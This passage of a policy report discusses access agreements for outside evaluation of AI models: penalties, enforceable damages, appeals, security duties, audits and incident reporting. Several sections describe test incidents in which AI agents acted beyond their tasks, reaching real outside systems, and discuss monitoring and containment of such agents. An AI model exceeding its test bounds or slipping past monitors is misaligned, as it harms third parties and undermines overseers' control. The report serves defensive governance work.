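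| Trying to identify people in safeguarded data | Permanent suspension and permanent loss of ESRC funding | 1-year suspension and 5 years without ESRC funding |
| Sharing controlled data with unauthorized users | Permanent suspension and permanent loss of ESRC funding | 5-year suspension and 5 years without ESRC funding |

The funding bans are possible because ESRC also pays for the data service. A model broker could notify a funder but couldn't make it withdraw a grant unless a large funder had agreed to back the broker's decisions. The agreement should let the broker notify funders only after it has established a breach, since a mistaken accusation could cost a laboratory its income.

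In these examples, the institution's penalty does not depend on whether it was at fault, although the service considers any mitigating circumstances the institution presents. If one person shares controlled data, every colleague at the university could therefore lose access for five years. For safeguarded data, the service also refuses to consider the consequences of a suspension, such as a researcher being unable to fulfil a contract. That rule would be harsh on a team evaluating a model shortly before its release, because even a two-week suspension could make the evaluation useless.

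### Penalties that need a statute

Under Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, a sworn researcher who wrongfully discloses confidential responses faces up to five years in prison. The statute, reproduced on the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but the Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure* page gives $250,000. The likely reason for the difference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), is that a general federal law on criminal fines may supersede the older figure.

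The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers information that US agencies collect only for statistics. The U.S. Code sets the maximum penalty for unlawfully disclosing this information at five years in prison, a $250,000 fine or both. The penalty applies only to people who know that the law forbids a disclosure and willfully make it anyway. A postdoc who attaches the wrong file to an email by mistake has probably not committed the offense.

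In the UK, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 allows up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The UK Data Service mentions a £2,000 fine in one table, but the section of the Act it quotes sets no figure for the most serious cases. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has said it will always seek prosecution unless the disclosure was unintentional and the researcher reported it, or it was a clear case of "reasonable belief", a defense for people who had good reason to think the information didn't identify anyone.

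The service designs its training so that someone who has passed a course on disclosure can't easily claim in their defense that they didn't recognize a disclosure. Training by a model broker could have a similar effect in a contract dispute, because whether a researcher has misused a model depends largely on what the researcher knew, and a training record would help to prove that.

These three statutes don't protect AI models. Ordinary criminal law covers some of the worst conduct. In the US, stealing a trade secret, which could include a model's weights, is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Regulatory fines are less likely to apply. The UK's data protection regulator can fine an organization up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual global turnover, whichever is greater, but only over personal data. A university might therefore be fined for leaking transcripts that contain patients'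 names, but probably not for leaking a model's weights.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2022) urged NIH to impose "stringent civil and criminal penalties (as allowed by law)" on investigators who break its data sharing policy. The qualifier in brackets is needed because even a government agency can't create a crime by rewriting its data policy. Congress would have to make the violation a crime, as it would for misuse of a restricted model.

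### When a court will enforce a fixed sum

Liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract and owed on breach, appeal to developers because the loss from a leak is hard to prove. Without them, a developer whose training method reached a competitor would have to show what the competitor gained and how soon it would have found the method anyway. With them, the developer has to prove only the breach. But US and UK courts refuse to enforce a sum they consider a penalty, and the two countries use different tests for this.

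Many US courts follow section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law. Under that section, a sum the contract sets for breach must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and how hard the loss is to prove. The parties get more latitude when the loss is harder to prove. If the breach clearly caused no loss, a court will not enforce a substantial sum.

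In *Pennie Carroll vs. REO, L.L.C* (2016), the Iowa Court of Appeals refused to enforce a contract clause against a departing real estate agent. Carroll had left a RE/MAX brokerage that normally kept 5% of the commission on each sale. For sales still pending when an agent left, the clause raised the brokerage's share to 52.5%, which cost Carroll tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody from the brokerage could explain why it had chosen that split or what the departure had cost, and it had not applied the clause to 15 other agents who had left in the previous 18 months. A broker or developer should therefore keep a written estimate of the loss each sum in its agreement is meant to cover, and apply the clause consistently.

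The UK Supreme Court took a broader view in Cavendish v Makdessi (2015), asking whether the sum was out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the contract performed. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it can't just be a wish to punish. Makdessi had sold control of an advertising business and then broken a promise not to compete with it. The court let the buyer withhold later payments worth tens of millions of dollars because it had a legitimate interest in the seller's loyalty. In a case decided alongside it, the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The company running the car park had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other drivers.

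### A $1 million charge for any disclosure

Suppose an access agreement requires a university to pay $1 million for "any unauthorized disclosure". A researcher pastes a password into the wrong group chat and reports the mistake, and the developer revokes the password within an hour. Two engineers then spend three eight-hour days each confirming that nobody used it. At $150 an hour, their time costs $7,200.

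A US court applying the Restatement test would probably refuse to enforce the charge, because it is almost 140 times the actual loss, which is small and easy to prove. The agreement also sets the same charge for a leaked password as for leaked weights, which suggests that nobody estimated the loss from a password. This weakens the argument the developer could make that a leaked password might have done far more damage, and that the parties had this in mind when they signed. The developer could still claim the $7,200 as ordinary damages.

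California courts would give the developer a slightly better chance. They ask whether the sum was reasonable when the parties signed, so it matters less that the password did no harm. But the sum must still bear a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have expected.

An English court would accept that the developer has a legitimate interest in making researchers careful with passwords, even when no harm follows. But $1 million for a mistake that took an hour to fix looks out of all proportion to that interest. The developer could best reply that secrecy, like Makdessi's loyalty, can't be divided into serious and trivial parts, but that is hard to accept for a password, which the developer can replace in minutes.

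If the university instead leaked the model's weights, the $1 million charge would probably pass both tests, because the loss could run to hundreds of millions of dollars and would be very hard to calculate.

The developer has two reasons to dislike the clause even then. A valid liquidated damages clause normally replaces ordinary damages for the same breach, so it would cap the developer's recovery at $1 million even if the developer had lost $300 million. English courts also judge a clause as it stood when the parties signed, and they don't rewrite a penalty to make it reasonable. If the clause is a penalty because it punishes trivial leaks so heavily, the developer may be unable to enforce it even if the weights leak.

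Separate sums would avoid most of these problems. The agreement could charge nothing for a password that the researcher reports promptly, $10,000 for one that the researcher knew about and concealed, and $100,000 for confidential transcripts. For the weights, it could set no fixed sum and rely on ordinary damages, up to any cap the parties have agreed. These figures are illustrative, and each would need its own estimate of the likely loss.

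If only the broker and the university sign the contract, a US court would compare the sum the university promised to pay the broker with the broker's own loss. That loss may be close to zero unless the broker would owe the developer money after a leak.

### How often NIH penalizes anyone

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations involving the agency's genetic database, dbGaP, up to July 2018, against 42,292 approved requests for data. That is about one violation for every 1,100 approvals.

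Fewer than 20 of the 38 cases were breaches by approved users or their teams. In 14 of those, NIH suspended someone's access for between one and six months, and it banned nobody permanently. So a user whose breach came to NIH's attention was quite likely to be suspended, but only for a short time. The case descriptions in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) attribute at least ten of the other cases to NIH itself, such as a software bug that recorded a rejection as an approval. Several more arose when scientists submitted data incorrectly.

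The length of a suspension did not always match the risk to the people in the data. A user who emailed unencrypted genetic data to approved colleagues lost access for one month. Three users who published or presented results before an embargo date each lost access for six months, although NIH says that embargo violations have no effect on the protection of participants. The embargo protects the scientists who collected the data, and NIH relies on them to keep submitting it. A model broker could easily end up punishing early publication more heavily than poor security too, because developers complain more loudly about early publication.

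The best figures for later years come from a 2025 report by GAO, the US congressional watchdog. NIH confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, or about seven a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and another seven were security breaches such as compromised servers. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, and nine were still under investigation in September 2024.

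The heaviest known penalty came in 2021, when NIH barred Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University, from its genetic data for three years. The university's provost called it the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025).

These counts show how NIH responds when it learns of a breach, but they are weak evidence of whether the penalties deter anyone. A low rate could mean that researchers fear the penalties, that they are careful anyway, or that NIH misses most breaches. NIH told GAO that it doesn't proactively check whether researchers encrypt the data or restrict physical access to their servers. It learns of violations from annual renewals, closing reports, researchers who report themselves and whistleblowers. A team that stored data on an unprotected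 server and never mentioned it would probably not appear in the figures. The rise since 2018 could likewise reflect more research, better detection or worse behavior.

Measuring deterrence would require comparing similar groups of researchers who face different penalties but the same checks. A broker with several hundred projects might eventually be able to make this comparison. In the meantime, it could publish anonymous case summaries like NIH's, which would at least show researchers the likely penalty for a given breach. No AI developer appears to publish such summaries for outside researchers.

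### Whether heavy penalties stop people reporting

The main argument against heavy penalties is that they make people hide mistakes that a broker needs to hear about immediately. If reporting a lost password means losing access for a year, a postdoc may delete the evidence and hope nobody finds out.

The usual response is to be more lenient with people who report their own breaches. UK Data Service does this for unintentional breaches and treats failure to report as a separate breach. But researchers who report promptly only "may receive" a lesser penalty, so they can't know in advance whether reporting will reduce theirs.

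NIH's early record also suggests that users who report their own mistakes may not get lighter penalties. Three users who did so before mid-2018 lost access for two, three and six months. The three-month suspension was for research outside the approved request, and most users who did the same without reporting it also lost access for three months. The two-month suspension was for uploading data to a cloud platform, where no unauthorized person saw it. NIH appears to have become more lenient since then. GAO found that NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who identified a violation themselves and corrected it quickly.

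A modest discount for self-reporting may not be enough to encourage it. Suppose a researcher has accidentally copied protected transcripts to a personal laptop and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out. The penalty is a 12-month suspension, halved for those who report. Reporting would lead to a six-month suspension, compared with an average of 1.2 months for keeping quiet. The researcher does better by keeping quiet unless the discount is at least 90% or the chance of discovery is at least 50%.

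A heavy penalty can help if it punishes concealment. If hiding the copy led to a five-year ban, staying silent would lead to six months of lost access on average, and even the halved suspension for reporting would be no longer than that. If a prompt report led to no suspension at all, reporting would clearly be the better choice. Few people calculate this coldly, and many would report the mistake regardless, but the example suggests that the gap between the two penalties matters more than the severity of either. An agreement could therefore guarantee that an honest mistake reported within 24 hours leads to nothing worse than retraining and a pause while the team fixes the problem. The guarantee should not cover deliberate misuse.

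Leniency helps small research groups much less. A university with 300 projects can survive a $1 million charge, but an evaluator with eight staff might have to close, so it may not apply for access at all. Reporting promptly would not protect it if one employee deliberately broke the rules. A five-year ban on the institution would be just as bad, since the evaluator may have no other work.

Scaling the sums to the organization's size would help. To protect small groups, a broker would cap penalties at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of annual income. The UK caps data protection fines at the greater of two such figures, so the percentage only raises the limit for large organizations. A small group can leak a model just as badly as a large one, which is a good reason to limit what it can take away, but a penalty it can't pay adds little protection.

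### Who decides, and who hears the appeal

Pesta's case is a useful test of procedure because the breaches were real and the research was very unpopular. Pesta had asked NIH for genetic data to study mental health and other topics, then co-wrote papers that linked differences in intelligence between racial groups to genetics. Other scientists complained, and in September 2019 NIH told Pesta to stop all work on the data, listed its questions and asked for an explanation.

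Twenty months later, in May 2021, NIH found that Pesta had done research outside an approved request, uploaded data to an unapproved outside server and failed to report a paper when renewing access. NIH rejected Pesta's appeal in August, citing further violations. After its own investigation, the university dismissed Pesta in early 2022.

Pesta sued university officials, alleging that the dismissal was motivated by a paper's conclusions. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected the claim in November 2025. The court called it "concerning" that the university's committee had apparently not passed Pesta's written questions to the people who complained. One committee member had also wanted the report to condemn the research more strongly as unethical, but the committee left out most of that language. The university had earlier approved a sabbatical for openly described research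 on the same subject. The judges held that no reasonable jury could find that the paper's content had motivated the dismissal, and that the university would have dismissed Pesta anyway.

NIH gave Pesta notice, a chance to respond, written reasons and an appeal, and an access agreement should provide the same. The process should also be much faster, since the model under study might no longer be in use after 20 months. A broker could aim to decide within ten working days and hear any appeal within another ten.

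Researchers penalised by the UK Data Service can appeal to its director or the director's nominee, but they have to show that the service got the facts wrong or that the penalty is disproportionate. The director can reduce the penalty but can also increase it, which may discourage people with a reasonable case. More seriously, the director can't reconsider a penalty imposed by the data's owner. In an agreement for access to an AI model, the owner is the developer, so a researcher whom the developer suspended for embarrassing it would have nobody to appeal to.

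Unless a clause prevents it, a developer can usually suspend a critic on its own. The First Amendment protects free speech only against the government, so Pesta could bring a claim against Cleveland State, a public university, but a critic suspended by a private company could not. Some US states read a duty of good faith into contracts, but courts seldom use it to override an express right to end access at any time. A safe harbor that only rules out lawsuits would not prevent a suspension either.

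The agreement should separate stopping the work from punishing the researcher. The developer could suspend access at once over a specific security concern, but the broker should make the final decision. The suspension should expire after five working days unless the developer has given the broker its evidence. It should cover only the access that creates the danger, so that researchers can still read their existing transcripts and publish finished work. If the broker finds no breach, the team should get the lost time back.

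The court's reasoning in Pesta's case also suggests a way to detect retaliation. Evidence of a bad motive can include punishment soon after the criticism, or lighter treatment of others who did the same thing. If a plaintiff shows that the speech was part of the motive, the officials must prove that they would have acted the same way without the speech. An access agreement could go further and place that burden on any developer that suspends a team within, say, 60 days of receiving a critical draft. The broker would be well placed to judge the developer's case because it would know how the developer had treated other teams for the same kind of breach.

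The broker isn't fully independent, since it needs developers to keep supplying models and possibly money. Appeals should therefore go to someone who works for neither the developer nor the broker and whom the researcher has accepted in advance. Even a successful appeal might not restore access, because courts are reluctant to force a company to keep working with someone it distrusts. The agreement could at least require the developer to reimburse the research team's costs and let whoever hears the appeal publish the decision.

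## Security duties and audits

The access agreement has to define good security before a broker can penalize a team for poor security. The right definition depends on what the team can access. A team that only sends questions to a model has to protect its access key and transcripts, while one that holds the weights has to protect something a foreign intelligence service might try to steal.

### Matching duties to access

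Hurel and colleagues link each kind of access to particular risks in their Access–Risk Matrix. They rate a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. They rate it as medium if the access makes the harm noticeably easier to cause, and low if the access contributes only indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

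| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
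| Tools and surroundings | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Security duties should match the risks of each level of access, rather than simply get stricter from one level to the next. Querying is among the safest kinds of access overall, but it is rated high-risk for getting past safeguards because anyone who can type a question can look for a jailbreak. An agreement for query access can require little computer security, but it needs firm rules on storing and reporting working jailbreaks. If a team can read the model's internals, its main duty is to prevent copying. If it can change them, the agreement should also require it to log every change and keep the altered version away from other users.

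Some of the experts behind these ratings came from AI developers. Google helped to fund the report and has a stake in which duties fall on developers. The results don't clearly favor developers, though, since Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical work to them.

The matrix is weakest on tools. The AISI and Irregular tests went wrong because agents had tools and an internet connection, yet that row has only two ratings. Hurel and colleagues wrote before those tests and chose to focus on harm that people cause or enable. They also left stolen credentials unrated in that row, although their report elsewhere lists them as a risk of the same kind of access. Anyone drafting a contract from the matrix should add a column for a model that acts outside its test, and rate tools and network access high.

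### Who carries out each control

Hurel and colleagues also sort controls against seven risks into 21 groups, with a technical, a procedural and a contractual group for each risk. They assign all seven technical groups to the developer alone, along with one procedural group that covers approving access and reviewing patterns of queries. The developer and the evaluator share the other 13. The list has no entry for tampering with the model, although they consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access. The closest control is retraining in an isolated space, which they list under jailbreaks.

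The technical controls include access keys that expire automatically and sign-in with more than one proof of identity. They also include trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that can hide the model's weights even from the people who run the machine. These duties reasonably fall to the developer while the model runs on its servers. If a broker hosts the model, the developer can't cancel an account on the broker's machines, so the duties have to move to the broker.

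Tests of agents complicate this because the developer's servers may compute the model's answers while the evaluator's computers run the tools the model uses to act. AISI's agents worked in virtual machines inside AISI's research environment, so AISI controlled their internet access even though Anthropic and OpenAI owned the models.

A broker could take over much of the shared work. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access, and want somebody to find and close dormant accounts. A broker can assess a university once on behalf of every developer. But the university will be the first to know when a postdoc leaves, and the developer knows how its model behaved in earlier tests. One workable division gives each duty to a single party.

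| Duty | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Keeping the weights from being copied | Whoever runs the servers that store them |
| Isolating an agent and watching it live | Whoever runs the machines its tools use |
| Assessing a team's security before access | Broker |
| Canceling expired and unused keys | Whoever issues the keys |
| Reporting that a researcher has left | Host institution |
| Warning about known dangerous behavior | Developer |

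### A vague duty or a named standard

Many agreements require only reasonable care or, like the HIPAA rule, appropriate safeguards. This wording can cover new threats without being amended, and it lets a three-person team do less than a large university. But after a leak, the parties may disagree about what it required. The developer might argue that any competent team would have encrypted the file, and the university might reply that few teams do. Naming a specific security standard in the agreement settles most of that dispute in advance.

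Since January 25, 2025, NIH has required users of its controlled-access genetic data to attest that the systems they store it on comply with the security standard NIST SP 800-171, according to Emory University's *Securing NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data*. NIST wrote the standard for organizations outside the federal government, such as companies and universities, that hold sensitive government information. Its second revision lists 110 requirements, covering matters such as who can log in, what the system records and how staff are trained. NIH includes the standard in new and renewed agreements whether or not it funds the researcher, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's guidance to its staff.

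An institution that falls short of the requirements can still sign the attestation if it has a plan of action for reaching full compliance, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025). A university that has signed may therefore meet every requirement, or may only have written down the ones it doesn't meet. NIH can take action over misleading statements, but an honest plan with no end date would not be misleading. An access agreement could require the university to attach its plan and give a date for closing each gap.

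NIH limits the burden by applying the attestation only to systems that store the genetic data, not to the whole institution. The University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management* explains that the lead researcher and an official who can bind the institution both sign the attestation. CASC (2025), a coalition of university computing centers, still called the rule a significant shift.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy for data from human participants. CASC (2026) supported its aims but objected that the draft seemed to extend the protections to all NIH-supported research that generates human data, throughout the research. A developer could make the same mistake by defining "confidential information" to include every model transcript, which would require the university to secure every laptop on which somebody reads one.

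The best available guide to the cost comes from the US Defense Department, which holds many of its contractors to the same NIST standard. In a 2024 rule, it estimated that a small firm would spend about $37,000 over three years on assessing itself, or about $105,000 if it needed an outside assessor. Those sums cover proving compliance, but not the equipment and staff time needed to comply. For an evaluator with eight staff, the outside assessment alone would take more than half of a $200,000 grant.

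A flexible standard isn't necessarily easier for a small group to meet. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared seven US regimes that enforce security rules in fields such as health care, nuclear power and payment cards. One security manager interviewed for the study said fixed rules were easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found them too rigid, and a security expert warned that organizations may complete a checklist and assume they are secure. But flexible rules require each organization to assess its own risks, which small health care providers struggled to do. A small evaluator may be better off following a fixed list of 15 measures than designing its own program.

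A more basic limitation of the NIST standard for AI models is that its purpose is to keep information confidential. A laboratory could encrypt every file and train every employee and still give an agent an internet connection it didn't need. Access agreements that allow tests of agents therefore need a second list of requirements that limit what the agents can access.

### Rules for testing agents

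The organizations involved in the summer's incidents have started to write that list. In August 2026, AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and redesign them on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Its hacking tests had been the only evaluations without fine-grained network controls. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

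AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it made the changes. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase and could resume most of its evaluations. The two-month pause is relevant to anyone negotiating an access agreement, because an evaluator that has to rebuild its environment may miss a model's release.

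In August, OpenAI promised to review within weeks how it handles outside tests. The review was to cover how it identifies the riskier tests, how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test must stop. It was also to produce clearer rules on notifying others of incidents. OpenAI also said it would contribute to a white paper that Irregular was preparing on running hacking tests safely. As of early December 2026, neither the white paper nor the results of the review appear to be public.

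Governments have moved faster. In October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The US government now calls advanced AI "super intelligence".) Several would work as contract terms almost as they stand. The agencies advise testers to:

- give an agent only the access its task needs, and tell it clearly where the task ends
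- let it reach only addresses on an approved list, through a gateway that somebody monitors
- use machines that they discard after a single test
- build a way to stop the agent quickly
- assume that it will often find and exploit any mistake in the setup.

An evaluator that accepts the last point in a contract gives up the defense that nobody expected a model to find an open connection.

Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers tests in which agents have tools or network access, or run with reduced safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown, and warns testers not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. An agreement that only required the evaluator to instruct the model to stay within bounds would not meet this guidance. Such instructions are useful, but something other than the model has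 to enforce the bounds.

Monitoring is harder to specify. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests because there is too much data for people to review. The US agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone. A clause requiring "live monitoring" should therefore name a person who will receive the alerts at any hour and has the authority to stop the test.

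All this guidance is voluntary and binds an evaluator only if the access agreement adopts it, although a court could treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Because the US agencies expect the details to keep changing, the agreement should name the edition it adopts and say how soon the parties must follow a new one.

### What a secure environment changes

NIH's security standard applies mainly to data that researchers download and store. The University of Kentucky tells its researchers that the secure environments NIH provides already meet the standard. A researcher who works in one of these environments leaves encryption, software updates and data deletion to the host. A similar environment for AI models could replace most of a small evaluator's compliance work with a short set of login rules.

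Researchers keep some security duties no matter who hosts the work, because they can still lend a key, photograph a screen or ask to export a file that contains more than it should. The agreement should make the host responsible for faults in the environment and the university responsible for what its people do there. Without that division, a university might have to pay for a leak from a server it did not control.

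The host also gains power over the research, because it decides what researchers can export. If it checks each export for dangerous detail, it needs a deadline, or slow checking will become another way to delay publication. The host can usually also see what researchers are doing. When the host is the developer, it may learn of an unwelcome result weeks before the team has finished testing it.

If the broker hosted the model, researchers would be protected from that, but the developer would have to hand its weights to an organization with a fraction of its security budget. Few developers are likely to agree to that on the basis of a standard written for unclassified government documents. Trusted execution environments might eventually let a broker run a model without being able to copy it. In the meantime, the developer could keep the model on its own servers while the broker hosts the tools,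 transcripts and analysis. The developer would still see each question, but not the team's notes or conclusions.

A broker's environment should meet a higher standard than any single researcher's, because one fault in a shared environment can affect every project, as Irregular's did.

### Reporting an incident

A notification clause must specify what triggers the duty to report, how quickly the report is due, and who receives it. A contract could borrow the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

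The word "uninstructed" would cause disputes in a contract. In Irregular's tests, models were told to attack an imaginary company, and one attacked a real site with the same name. The evaluator could argue that the model followed its instructions, so there was no control incident. The agencies' examples include agents that exploit human mistakes, which suggests that the incident would count, but a notification clause shouldn't depend on settling that dispute. The definition also excludes actions caused by an attacker who hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. A simpler trigger would be any contact with a system that isn't on the approved list, whatever the reason.

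Notification deadlines add up when contracts form a chain. If the university has 24 hours to tell the broker, and the broker has 24 hours to tell the developer, the developer may hear nothing for two days. A subcontractor at the start of the chain with its own 24-hour deadline would make it three. Each party should have to notify everyone who needs to know, all at the same time.

AISI's test shows how a slow notice can delay a wider investigation. AISI discovered and stopped the activity on the morning of July 28, but OpenAI didn't hear about it until August 3. The delay probably didn't allow those agents to do more harm, but for six days OpenAI couldn't use the discovery to check whether its model was doing the same thing elsewhere. It had reason to check, because on July 29 Irregular told OpenAI of an incident in a separate environment.

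AISI had a fair reason for taking time, since it had to review 122 runs and establish which model had done what. But a first notice doesn't require that work. It could be two sentences saying that agents using certain models had acted outside a test and that the tests had stopped. The full account could follow within days.

| Event | First notice | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its test, or weights leave the environment | By phone, within 1 hour of discovery | Developer and broker |
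| Somebody loses a key or exposes transcripts | Within 24 hours | Developer and broker |
| An outsider's system is affected | Within 24 hours of identifying the outsider | The outsider |
| A near miss | Within 10 working days | Broker, which passes on the lesson without names |

Under these terms, AISI would have notified both developers by midday on July 28. But the agents had been active since July 25, and the deadline runs only from discovery. An evaluator that never checked its logs would never have to report anything, so the duty to notify works only alongside the duty to monitor.

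Outsiders may notice an attack first. The US agencies advise testers to set up a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents. A broker could publish one contact address for all its projects, but that address would have been of little use to the software maintainer in AISI's test, who had no way of knowing that a government institute was behind the false identities. The broker could also give the address to code-hosting sites and cloud companies, which can often trace an account when the victim can't.

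### An order to exclude foreign nationals

Security duties also include controlling who can log in, and a government can change who is allowed at short notice. On June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government cited national security and a possible jailbreak. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulty of complying selectively. By late July AISI, part of the UK government, was testing Mythos 5, so the suspension had ended by then for at least one foreign evaluator.

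Suppose a similar order arrives while a broker is running a project with 12 researchers at an American university, five of whom aren't US citizens. The developer receives the order and must legally comply, but it may see only one account in the university's name. The broker has checked the researchers' identities, but perhaps not their nationalities. Only the university already has that information, in its visa and payroll records.

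Even the university would need to see the order's exact wording. Ordinary US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but they generally exempt permanent residents. An order that covers "any foreign national" might not exempt them. If two of the five hold green cards, the university can't tell who must stop work until it knows which definition applies.

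The agreement should therefore require the developer to send the broker the relevant text of the order at once, the university to certify within a day which accounts the order covers, and the broker to switch those accounts off. The university could answer yes or no for each account, so that neither the broker nor the developer would have to keep copies of passports. This works only if each researcher has a separate account. If they shared one, the broker would have to cut off all 12 people, much as Anthropic did with its customers.

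Other screening rules are easier to apply. NIH's proposed policy would require data repositories to confirm the identity of people who request data and restrict sharing with institutions in "countries of concern", according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules. A broker can check an institution's address far more easily than each employee's nationality. But checking addresses wouldn't satisfy an order like the one in June, under which a French postdoc loses access whether they work in Boston or Paris.

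Nobody in the project has done anything wrong when this happens, so the agreement should not treat the suspension as a breach by anyone. Deadlines should pause, and researchers should be able to publish finished work where the order allows it. If the broker is based outside the United States, almost all its researchers could lose access on the same day. No contract can prevent that, but a broker that also offered models from other countries could keep some projects going.

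### Who may inspect whom

An audit right lets one party check whether another is meeting its security duties. In a chain of two contracts, the developer can normally inspect the broker, and the broker can inspect the university. The developer can't inspect the university unless a clause allows it, and it usually shouldn't need to. A broker reduces the number of inspections, much as it reduces the number of contracts, if it inspects every university and one independent auditor inspects the broker for all the developers.

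The broker's auditor should be independent of the developers, because a developer's own security staff might see a rival's unreleased model or a draft paper criticizing their employer during an inspection. An independent auditor can report whether the broker cancels its keys on time without passing on anyone's transcripts. The auditor will also need a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for urgent dangers.

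Data providers already inspect the institutions they supply. NHS England audits organizations that receive its data, publishes the reports and later checks whether the organizations have fixed the problems. The US National Center for Education Statistics, which licenses confidential data on schools and students, reserves the right to inspect a licensee's premises without warning. Surprise visits work well when the data is on one computer in a locked room, but they are less useful for a cloud service, where the evidence is in access logs that an auditor can read remotely.

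A template agreement could allow one routine audit a year with ten working days' notice, and an immediate audit after an incident. The developers would pay for routine audits through the broker's fees, and the audited party would pay for a follow-up if the first audit found a serious fault. Small evaluators shouldn't pay for routine audits, or the cost will become another reason not to apply.

Developers can also use audits to put pressure on researchers. A developer that has just received a critical draft could demand an inspection that occupies a team of four for two weeks. The broker should therefore decide when to inspect a research team, and the developer should have to show a specific concern before asking for an extra visit.

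An audit accomplishes little unless somebody has to fix the faults it finds. A fault that puts people in danger, such as an unmonitored internet connection, should stop the test until the team repairs it. The team might have 30 days to fix less urgent faults, and the auditor would check the repairs. A team that missed the deadline would face the agreement's ordinary penalties.

### Self-certification, outside certification and inspection

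The cheapest way to check compliance is to ask people to sign a statement that they comply, but such statements have a poor record. In the early years of HIPAA, the US health department relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. Mitch and colleagues report that when the department began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic protection for electronic records.

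Defense contractors did no better when the Defense Department let them attest to their own compliance. The department audited a sample in 2019 and found that they didn't consistently apply the required controls. Some hadn't set up multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to stay eligible for contracts. The contractors had attested to the same NIST standard that NIH now uses, and NIH also relies on signatures and doesn't routinely check researchers' servers. A model broker that copied NIH's attestation would have good reason to expect similar results.

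Outside certification has also failed. Companies that handle payment cards use scanning tools to show that their systems are secure, but researchers found that some scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. The US government's program for approving cloud services was thorough but slow, and some agencies used services it hadn't approved. If a broker takes four months to certify a laboratory, some researchers may go back to ordinary customer accounts, which the broker doesn't control.

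Inspection requires staff, and the health department had as few as 60 investigators at one point, while HIPAA covers more than a million organizations. A broker has a much easier task. If it inspected eight of its forty universities each year, chosen at random, each would have a 20% chance of a visit that year and about a 67% chance of at least one visit over five years (1 − 0.8⁵). It could also make extra visits to teams whose reports suggest a problem, as the US nuclear regulator does with power plants.

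Mitch and colleagues could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because organizations publish little data on how secure they are. The HIPAA and defense audits show that self-certification misses failures, but they don't measure how many leaks an inspection prevents.

The best way to check security depends on the type of access. For researchers who only query a model, a signed statement and occasional random checks should be enough, because the developer can cancel a key in minutes. A host that runs a shared environment should have an outside assessment every year, since many projects depend on it. Anyone who holds weights should expect inspection both before and after the transfer, because nobody can recall the weights if an inspection finds a fault only after the transfer.

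### Checking the developer

Developers make promises too, and researchers usually can't tell whether developers keep them. Suppose a team has six weeks to test one version of a model, and in week three the developer replaces it with an updated version without telling the team. The team's paper would then report results from two models as if they came from one. The developer could also read the team's unpublished transcripts, or leave on a safeguard it had agreed to switch off.

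An auditor can check some of this without learning much. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one of the model's weights produces a different code. If an auditor with access to the developer's servers confirmed that the fingerprint was the same in the first week and the sixth, the researchers would know that the weights hadn't changed. The auditor could also check for snooping by looking at logs of who opened the transcripts.

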